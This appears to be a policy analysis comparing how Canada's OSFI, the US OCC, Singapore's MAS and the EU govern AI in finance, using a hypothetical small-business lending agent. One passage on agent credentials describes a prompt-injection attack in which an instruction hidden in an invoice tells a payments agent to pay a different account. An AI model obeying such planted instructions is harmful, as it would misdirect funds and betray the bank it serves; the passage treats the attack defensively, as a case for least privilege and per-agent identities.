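The April bulletin deals mainly with attackers, and the July one with an institution's own AI. OSFI advises institutions to keep sensitive data out of public AI tools, check AI-written code for flaws before using it, and test what happens when an AI service fails. It also suggests making suppliers disclose whether and how they use AI. Otherwise, a bank may not learn that a vendor has added a language model to a product the bank bought years ago.

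OSFI's suggestion to treat AI outputs as "inputs to decision-making rather than definitive outcomes" fits agentic AI poorly, because an agent that moves money has already made the decision by the time anyone reads its output. OSFI partly solves this by recommending approval checkpoints for high-impact actions, but like AGILE's sponsors, it does not define "high-impact".

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes the bulletin as an AI "lens" on guidelines that institutions already follow, and advises institutions to review whether their existing frameworks deal with AI properly. That is good advice, and it also shows how a discretionary document can become hard to ignore once lawyers tell clients to check themselves against it.

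### An agent's login, from AGILE to B-13

The rules on access for AI agents show how OSFI's documents fit together. AGILE recommends giving each agent a digital identity so that a bank can tell which agent took each action. This is useful, but a programmer would need more detail to build it.

In its July bulletin, OSFI suggests giving each AI agent a unique identity and "least privilege", which means only the permissions it needs for its task. The agent would get access when it needs it, through credentials that soon expire. It could use only tools on an approved list, and the bank would log and review its activity.

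An agent that pays a bank's suppliers might be able to send up to $20,000 an hour. If a thief stole its credential and nobody noticed, the thief could take up to $43.2 million if the credential lasted 90 days, but no more than $5,000 if it lasted 15 minutes.

Short-lived credentials are much less useful if the attacker controls the agent. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone might hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to pay a different account. The agent would use its own valid credential and renew it whenever it expired. Least privilege would still help, since the bank could allow payments only to suppliers that an employee had approved. A unique identity would let the bank find the agent's payments in its logs and shut down that agent without stopping the others.

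OSFI links these practices to B-13's principles 5, 8 and 14 to 16, citing the last three for defending against and detecting attacks. The document describing the practices is the most specific, but it has little force compared with B-13. A bank could tell its supervisor that it meets B-13 by some other method, such as keeping its agents on a network that can't reach the payment system. Having no controls on agents at all would be harder to defend.

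None of this applies to the treasury agents of a bank's corporate customers, which the bank does not control.

### Is the problem too few rules or too many?

AGILE's sponsors want regulators to clarify how existing rules apply to AI. Institutions have to deal with 14 jurisdictions, presumably the federal government, the ten provinces and the three territories. A bank that launched an AI investment adviser across Canada would answer to OSFI for the soundness of the model, to FCAC for its treatment of banking customers, and to provincial securities regulators for the investment advice. It might also have to comply with Quebec's privacy law.

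OSFI says it is "technology-neutral", which means it regulates the risks of a technology and not the technology itself. According to its backgrounder on E-23, the guideline applies to every type of model and does not prohibit any modelling approach. So an institution doesn't have to wonder whether a new language model is exempt, or wait for OSFI to write rules for it.

Guideline E-23 does not specify how much control is enough. During the consultation on it, institutions asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses of generative AI, such as using ChatGPT to summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI replied that it had added some clarity and that institutions were "empowered to make risk-intelligent decisions" about ratings. When they asked how often to review models, OSFI said the rating should determine the frequency.

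These answers give a large bank useful freedom, because it has specialists who can design a rating system and defend it. A small insurer might prefer a plain rule that it can follow with two employees. It also has a lot to read, since the July bulletin refers to several OSFI guidelines and links to nine further documents, including some from American agencies and Singapore's central bank.

Worked examples would help more than another set of principles. OSFI could publish anonymised cases in which it accepted or rejected an institution's rating of an AI system, and explain why. The examples would not have to be binding, and OSFI could replace them as the technology changed.

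OSFI can't resolve disagreements with other regulators on its own, however clear its documents are. BLG reports that OSFI and Quebec's Autorité des marchés financiers have run a joint climate risk exercise with more than 250 federally and provincially regulated institutions. A similar exercise on AI could show where the two regulators' expectations for the same system differ.

### From "technology-neutral" to a safety code

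In late 2024, OSFI planned to deal with AI by strengthening its existing guidelines, starting with the one on model risk, according to its *Annual Risk Outlook* for that period. In July 2026, OSFI still said its focus was "not the technology itself".

OSFI's head, Peter Routledge, told reporters on 7 October 2026 that it was considering a "safety code" for AI in financial institutions. He had asked institutions a year earlier whether they were bold enough, but now described powerful models and agents with little human oversight as "frightening", Chouiekh reports. He said OSFI had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards.

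There was no draft of the code and no approved timetable, though Routledge said a consultation could begin as early as spring 2027. The code would go further than the bulletins. It would probably build on the forum's work and on OSFI's cooperation with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. OSFI could therefore come to expect institutions to follow some of AGILE's voluntary advice.

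The next day, OSFI (2026) released a semi-annual update to its risk outlook. AI had not been a top risk in the spring edition. The update focused on how frontier AI can worsen cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks. The Canadian Press reports that OSFI called on institutions to strengthen their governance, controls and testing.

OSFI's choice of frontier AI as the focus of its fall update is better evidence that its priorities had changed than its decision to publish an update. OSFI says it may publish one if risks "evolve significantly", so publishing one suggests concern, but it also did so in 2024, and geopolitical and economic risks had intensified too.

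### The case for minimum standards

Routledge wants a "minimum level of safety or resilience" so that a weakness at one institution does not spread to others. Suppose 20 institutions are connected, and an attacker who breaks into any of them can use it to reach the rest. In a given year, 19 of them each have a 1% chance of a break-in, and the weakest has a 20% chance. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

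1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.80 ≈ 34%

If the 19 stronger institutions halve their risk, the overall risk falls to about 27%. If only the weakest institution cuts its risk, from 20% to 5%, the overall risk falls to about 22%. Improving the weakest institution therefore helps everyone more, although the other 19 can't force it to improve.

Voluntary advice is least likely to reach weak institutions. Banks with large security teams read OSFI's bulletins closely and were probably already doing much of what they recommend. A weak institution may also decide that a control isn't worth the money, because other institutions would bear much of the damage from a break-in. A minimum standard removes that choice and protects careful institutions from competitors that save money by skipping tests.

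### The case against them

Banks already operate under many rules. When reporters asked about Mythos in April, the Canadian Bankers Association said its members managed AI risks through "long-standing, sector‑specific regulatory requirements" and their own frameworks, according to The Star. Routledge said Canadian banks were generally prepared, though some were ahead of others. If the problem is a few weak institutions, OSFI could use its existing powers against them without imposing a new code on every institution.

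Speed is a more serious problem. OSFI published the draft of E-23 in November 2023, and the guideline takes effect in May 2027, almost three and a half years later. If OSFI published a draft safety code in spring 2027 and the process took as long, the code would take effect in the second half of 2030. Any rule about particular models or techniques would be out of date by then.

Some institutions would treat the code's minimum as a target. A detailed code could encourage the form-filling that participants in the first forum warned about, and it could increase concentration if small institutions all bought the same product to meet it. The code would not cover provincially regulated credit unions unless the provinces adopted it.

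OSFI would also need people who can enforce a safety code. Routledge said that OSFI has enough staff overall but needs more AI specialists, at a time when federal agencies are under pressure to limit hiring. A supervisor who doesn't understand AI agents can confirm that a bank has a policy on them but can't judge whether it works.

These objections are strongest against a long code that prescribes methods. A short code could require results that supervisors can test, whatever the technology. For example, an institution might have to show that it can list every AI agent with access to its payment systems and shut down any of them within ten minutes. It might also have to isolate a critical system within a day if it can't patch a serious flaw. Supervisors could check either requirement with an unannounced drill.

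Standards like these also make sense because a failure could harm other institutions. OSFI has less reason to set a minimum accuracy for a bank's marketing model that predicts who wants a credit card, since the bank would bear most of the cost of a bad prediction.

OSFI could put the most urgent parts in place before 2030. After a short consultation, it could add a few practices from the July bulletin to B-13, such as unique identities for agents. Institutions that already follow the bulletin would have little extra to do, and supervisors would have a firmer basis for pressing the others to adopt these practices.

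## How financial regulators elsewhere handle the same risks

Regulators in the United States, Singapore and the European Union worry about much the same risks as AGILE's sponsors, but they ask different things of institutions.

The differences are easier to see in a hypothetical case where a bank uses an AI agent to make loans of up to $100,000 to small businesses. The agent reads each application, retrieves the applicant's bank and tax records, decides whether to lend, and pays out approved loans, all without involving an employee. It handles 400 applications a day.

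AGILE would call for human oversight of the agent's "material decisions", good documentation, checks on any supplier and openness with applicants. It has no scale for rating uses of AI by risk, so the bank would decide for itself which loans are material. AGILE would not require the bank to prove anything to anyone, but OSFI's Guideline E-23 will require it to rate and document the agent from May 2027.

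### The US framework for "super intelligence"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States, including some owned by RBC, TD and BMO. On 4 November 2026 it issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026).

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses human abilities. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything the US government used to call artificial intelligence, because the recent Executive Order 14434 changed the term. One of its examples is a "simple rules-based agent".

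The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and cybersecurity, into six pillars. The questions in the last column apply them to the lending agent.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | A question about the lending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Can it raise its own $100,000 limit? |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Can the bank get the money back after a bad loan? |
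| Control | Safeguards against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which loans need an employee's approval? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | Whom does the system alert if approvals double overnight? |
| Resilience | How the bank contains a failure and keeps working | Can staff process applications if the bank suspends the agent? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did auditors last test the $100,000 limit? |

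The resilience pillar of the OCC's framework covers more than AGILE's controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank's plans may address outside agents that interact with it through its own channels. These would include corporate customers' treasury agents, so an examiner could ask how the bank would detect them and handle sudden withdrawals.

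The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A bad loan is a credit risk whether a person or an AI agent approved it, and the bank should manage it as one. Banks also don't need a separate statement of how much AI risk they will accept (a "risk appetite"), although the framework mentions that a board may set one.

### How the OCC grades uses of AI

The OCC suggests that banks classify a use of AI by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed to the software) and the degree of human oversight. The lending agent would probably get a high grade because it can lose a lot of money, makes the whole decision and works without an employee. The OCC calls its method for sorting uses into tiers "illustrative", so a bank can use a different one.

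A system's risk depends less on its technical sophistication than on what it can do. The OCC points out that a simple program that can send payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC distinguishes between two forms of human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves an action before it happens, while a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. The first takes much more staff time. If each application takes 15 minutes to check, checking all 400 applications a day takes 100 hours, or more than a dozen employees. One employee on the loop could check a random 20 in five hours.

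Suppose a faulty update then gives each of the agent's decisions a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the day's sample includes at least one wrong decision is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Even if the employee recognises mistakes on sight, they would need five or six days, on average, to come across one, and by then the agent would have made about 22. A bank might accept this delay for $5,000 loans but not for $100,000 ones. Morrison Foerster lists volume and reversibility among the factors that may determine how closely people should be involved.

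If human oversight counts toward the grade, a bank could add an employee who approves nearly everything and then argue that the agent belongs in a lower tier. OSFI avoids this problem in E-23 by having institutions rate a model's risk before accounting for controls.

### Guidance for examiners, not banks

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no new expectations for banks and has no enforceable standards. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Most of the framework's suggestions are things a bank "may" or "could" do.

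US regulations also limit how examiners can use guidance. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules, examiners will not formally criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, and the OCC will not take enforcement action for it. But examiners may refer to guidance for examples of safe and sound conduct. If the lending agent had no spending limit, an examiner could call this an unsafe practice and cite the framework for an example of a better one. Banks therefore have good reason to read the framework, even though the OCC wrote it for someone else.

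The OCC's approach is voluntary, but binding laws still apply to the lending agent. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, small businesses that a lender turns down can find out the main reasons, whether or not software made the decision.

In April 2026, the OCC and two other federal agencies updated their guidance on model risk, partly to reduce the burden on banks (OCC, 2026). The OCC applies those principles to AI, except generative and agentic AI. An opinion piece in American Banker objected that the guidance left open who governs AI agents, and asked whether banks could name the individual accountable for each one. The November framework suggests that banks name accountable executives and owners for their uses of AI, but they are not required to do so, which leaves a gap in accountability.

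### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, asks for more. On 7 October 2026, it issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). They have similar force to an OSFI guideline. MAS doesn't fine institutions for departing from its guidelines, but it can consider departures when it judges how risky an institution is.

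Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists Singapore's main expectations. Institutions should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the danger. The bank would still be accountable for its lending agent's decisions if it bought the agent from a supplier (CNA, *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*, 2026).

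MAS comes closer than the OCC to treating AI as a separate risk, since it has written separate guidelines and expects boards to set a clear risk appetite as part of overseeing AI. It also grades uses differently, proposing in its November 2025 draft to assess each one by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. Including complexity is reasonable because it affects how easily a bank can find a fault, even though, as the OCC points out, it is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. For example, a language model might judge two identical bakeries differently because their owners worded their applications differently, and a bank that tested only one wording would miss this.

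The draft would also require the bank to list the agent in an inventory and apply controls such as testing and human oversight. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is phasing in its AI risk requirements. Those on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability start a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period, Mondaq reports.

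In March 2026 MAS published a toolkit with case studies, written with banks, insurers and other firms, and the banking association released a handbook on generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes both. OSFI has published no comparable set of worked examples for E-23.

MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on AI agents. MAS and a group of firms have also proposed a safeguard that would suit the lending agent well. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes it as a checkpoint that verifies and records each action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The checkpoint could block a $150,000 loan however the agent had arrived at that figure, and it could do so 400 times a day without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But it enforces only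 the limits the bank has set, so it would let through a $90,000 loan to a business that is about to fail.

### The EU's two laws

In the EU, legislators rather than banks decide which uses of AI are "high-risk." The AI Act, which became law in 2024, lists these uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for their life or health insurance. The list exempts the detection of financial fraud.

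The credit entry covers only "natural persons", so it makes the lending agent's use high-risk when a baker trading under her own name applies for a loan, but not when she forms a company and applies for the same loan. The entry would probably apply again if the agent checked her personal credit because she had guaranteed the company's loan. Many small lenders ask for such guarantees, so a bank would be wise to treat the whole system as high-risk.

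A bank that built its own agent would have to manage the agent's risks, use suitable data, document how it works, keep automatic logs and design it so people can oversee it. The bank would have to assess whether the agent met these requirements before using it, and consider the effect on applicants' fundamental rights. It would also have to tell the baker it was using the agent and, if she asked after a refusal, explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

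None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a week beforehand an amendment postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It treats an AI agent like any other computer system. If an outside company supplies the agent, the bank must record the contract in a register. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs audit rights and a plan for leaving the supplier. The bank must test its systems and report major incidents, with a first notice due within 24 hours of learning of the problem. These rules help keep a lending service running, but they do little for an applicant who is wrongly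 refused a loan when the agent is working reliably.

### The lending agent under all four approaches

| | AGILE | US (OCC) | Singapore (MAS) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | No | MAS expects institutions to follow it, but it is not law | Yes |
| Is AI a separate risk? | Mostly not: AI joins existing monitoring and stress tests | No | Partly: separate guidelines and explicit board oversight | Yes in the AI Act, no in DORA |
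| How dangerous is the agent? | The bank decides whether its loans are "material" | Probably high, given its consequences and autonomy | Probably high, given its impact and the bank's reliance on it | High-risk if it assesses a person, but not if it assesses only a company |
| What must the bank be able to show? | Nothing | Nothing under the framework, but examiners may ask about limits, approvals, ownership and tests | Clear accountability, risk controls and management of suppliers | For people: documentation, logs, oversight and explanations. For all loans: resilience tests, incident reports and supplier records |
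| When does it apply? | Since March 2026 | Since November 2026 | October 2027 and October 2028 | AI Act: December 2027. DORA: since January 2025 |

### Speed, certainty and cost

Voluntary advice is much quicker to write and change than legislation. The OCC issued its framework about a month after the executive order appeared in the Federal Register, and plans to update it regularly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people were thinking about agents that could approve a loan and send the money. The Act's credit duties will start more than six and a half years later.

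DORA is just as binding but has aged better. It requires firms to keep their systems running and know their suppliers, whatever technology they use, so legislators didn't have to amend it when AI agents arrived. Rules seem to become outdated quickly because they are detailed, not because they are binding, which supports a short safety code for Canada over a detailed one.

Binding rules are supposed to give certainty, and the AI Act does tell banks in advance that scoring a person's credit is high-risk. Postponing the August 2026 deadline by 16 months weakened that advantage, because banks that had their documents ready had spent money earlier than necessary and competitors that had done nothing got more time. Some banks may now put off preparing in the hope of another delay.

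Voluntary approaches create a different kind of uncertainty, because they leave more to individual supervisors. A partner at the law firm Duane Morris, commenting on other OCC changes to bank examinations, told Banking Dive that examiner discretion can "cut both ways" and lead to inconsistency. With no rule to point to, a bank might find that one examiner accepts a sample of 20 loans a day while another wants every loan over $50,000 checked.

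The strongest reason for binding minimum requirements is to protect the customers of careless lenders. If such a lender refuses a baker a loan, the baker can't demand anything under AGILE.

Compulsory rules cost small institutions more for each loan they make, but regulators can reduce the difference. The OCC tells examiners to tailor their work to a community bank's size and complexity. MAS proposed that institutions making little use of AI would need only basic policies, and that foreign firms' branches could use their parent's framework, according to Mondaq. DORA has simpler requirements for some small firms. The AI Act's requirements depend more on how AI is used than on the lender's size. This is harder on small lenders but fair to applicants, who lose just as much when a small lender wrongly refuses them. A small lender that buys its AI agent would leave most of the technical documentation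 to the supplier.

### Which approach has changed practice?

There is little evidence so far. Of these binding laws, only DORA has main duties that already apply to the lending agent, and it isn't specifically about AI. The OCC's framework is a month old, and Singapore's guidelines have not taken effect. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, on the OECD's AI blog, Nassr and Mueller (2026) add that firms' use of AI is hard to evaluate because data on it is limited.

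Some indirect evidence suggests that institutions respond to rules they expect to become firm. In 2023, some Canadian institutions were waiting for final rules, although their caution doesn't show that rules make AI safer. Firms in Singapore helped write the toolkit while the guidelines were still a draft, though they may have done so partly to influence the result.

Regulators have drawn different conclusions from experience. MAS published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, reviewed major banks' use of AI in 2024, and then decided to set firmer expectations in guidelines that Fintech News Singapore reports build on that review. US agencies, by contrast, replaced their older guidance on model risk in 2026, partly to reduce the burden on banks. Neither decision proves that the approach works, since politics and the size of the banking system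 also affect such choices.

Making a requirement binding may change little if nobody knows how to meet it. Nassr and Mueller report that many find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, and that others struggle to set fairness thresholds.

Singapore's staggered start gives MAS a chance to collect better evidence. MAS could plant errors in a sample of loan applications before October 2027 and again after October 2028, and record how many each bank catches. If OSFI ran the same test in Canada over the same period, the two regulators could compare how much banks improved under different rules.
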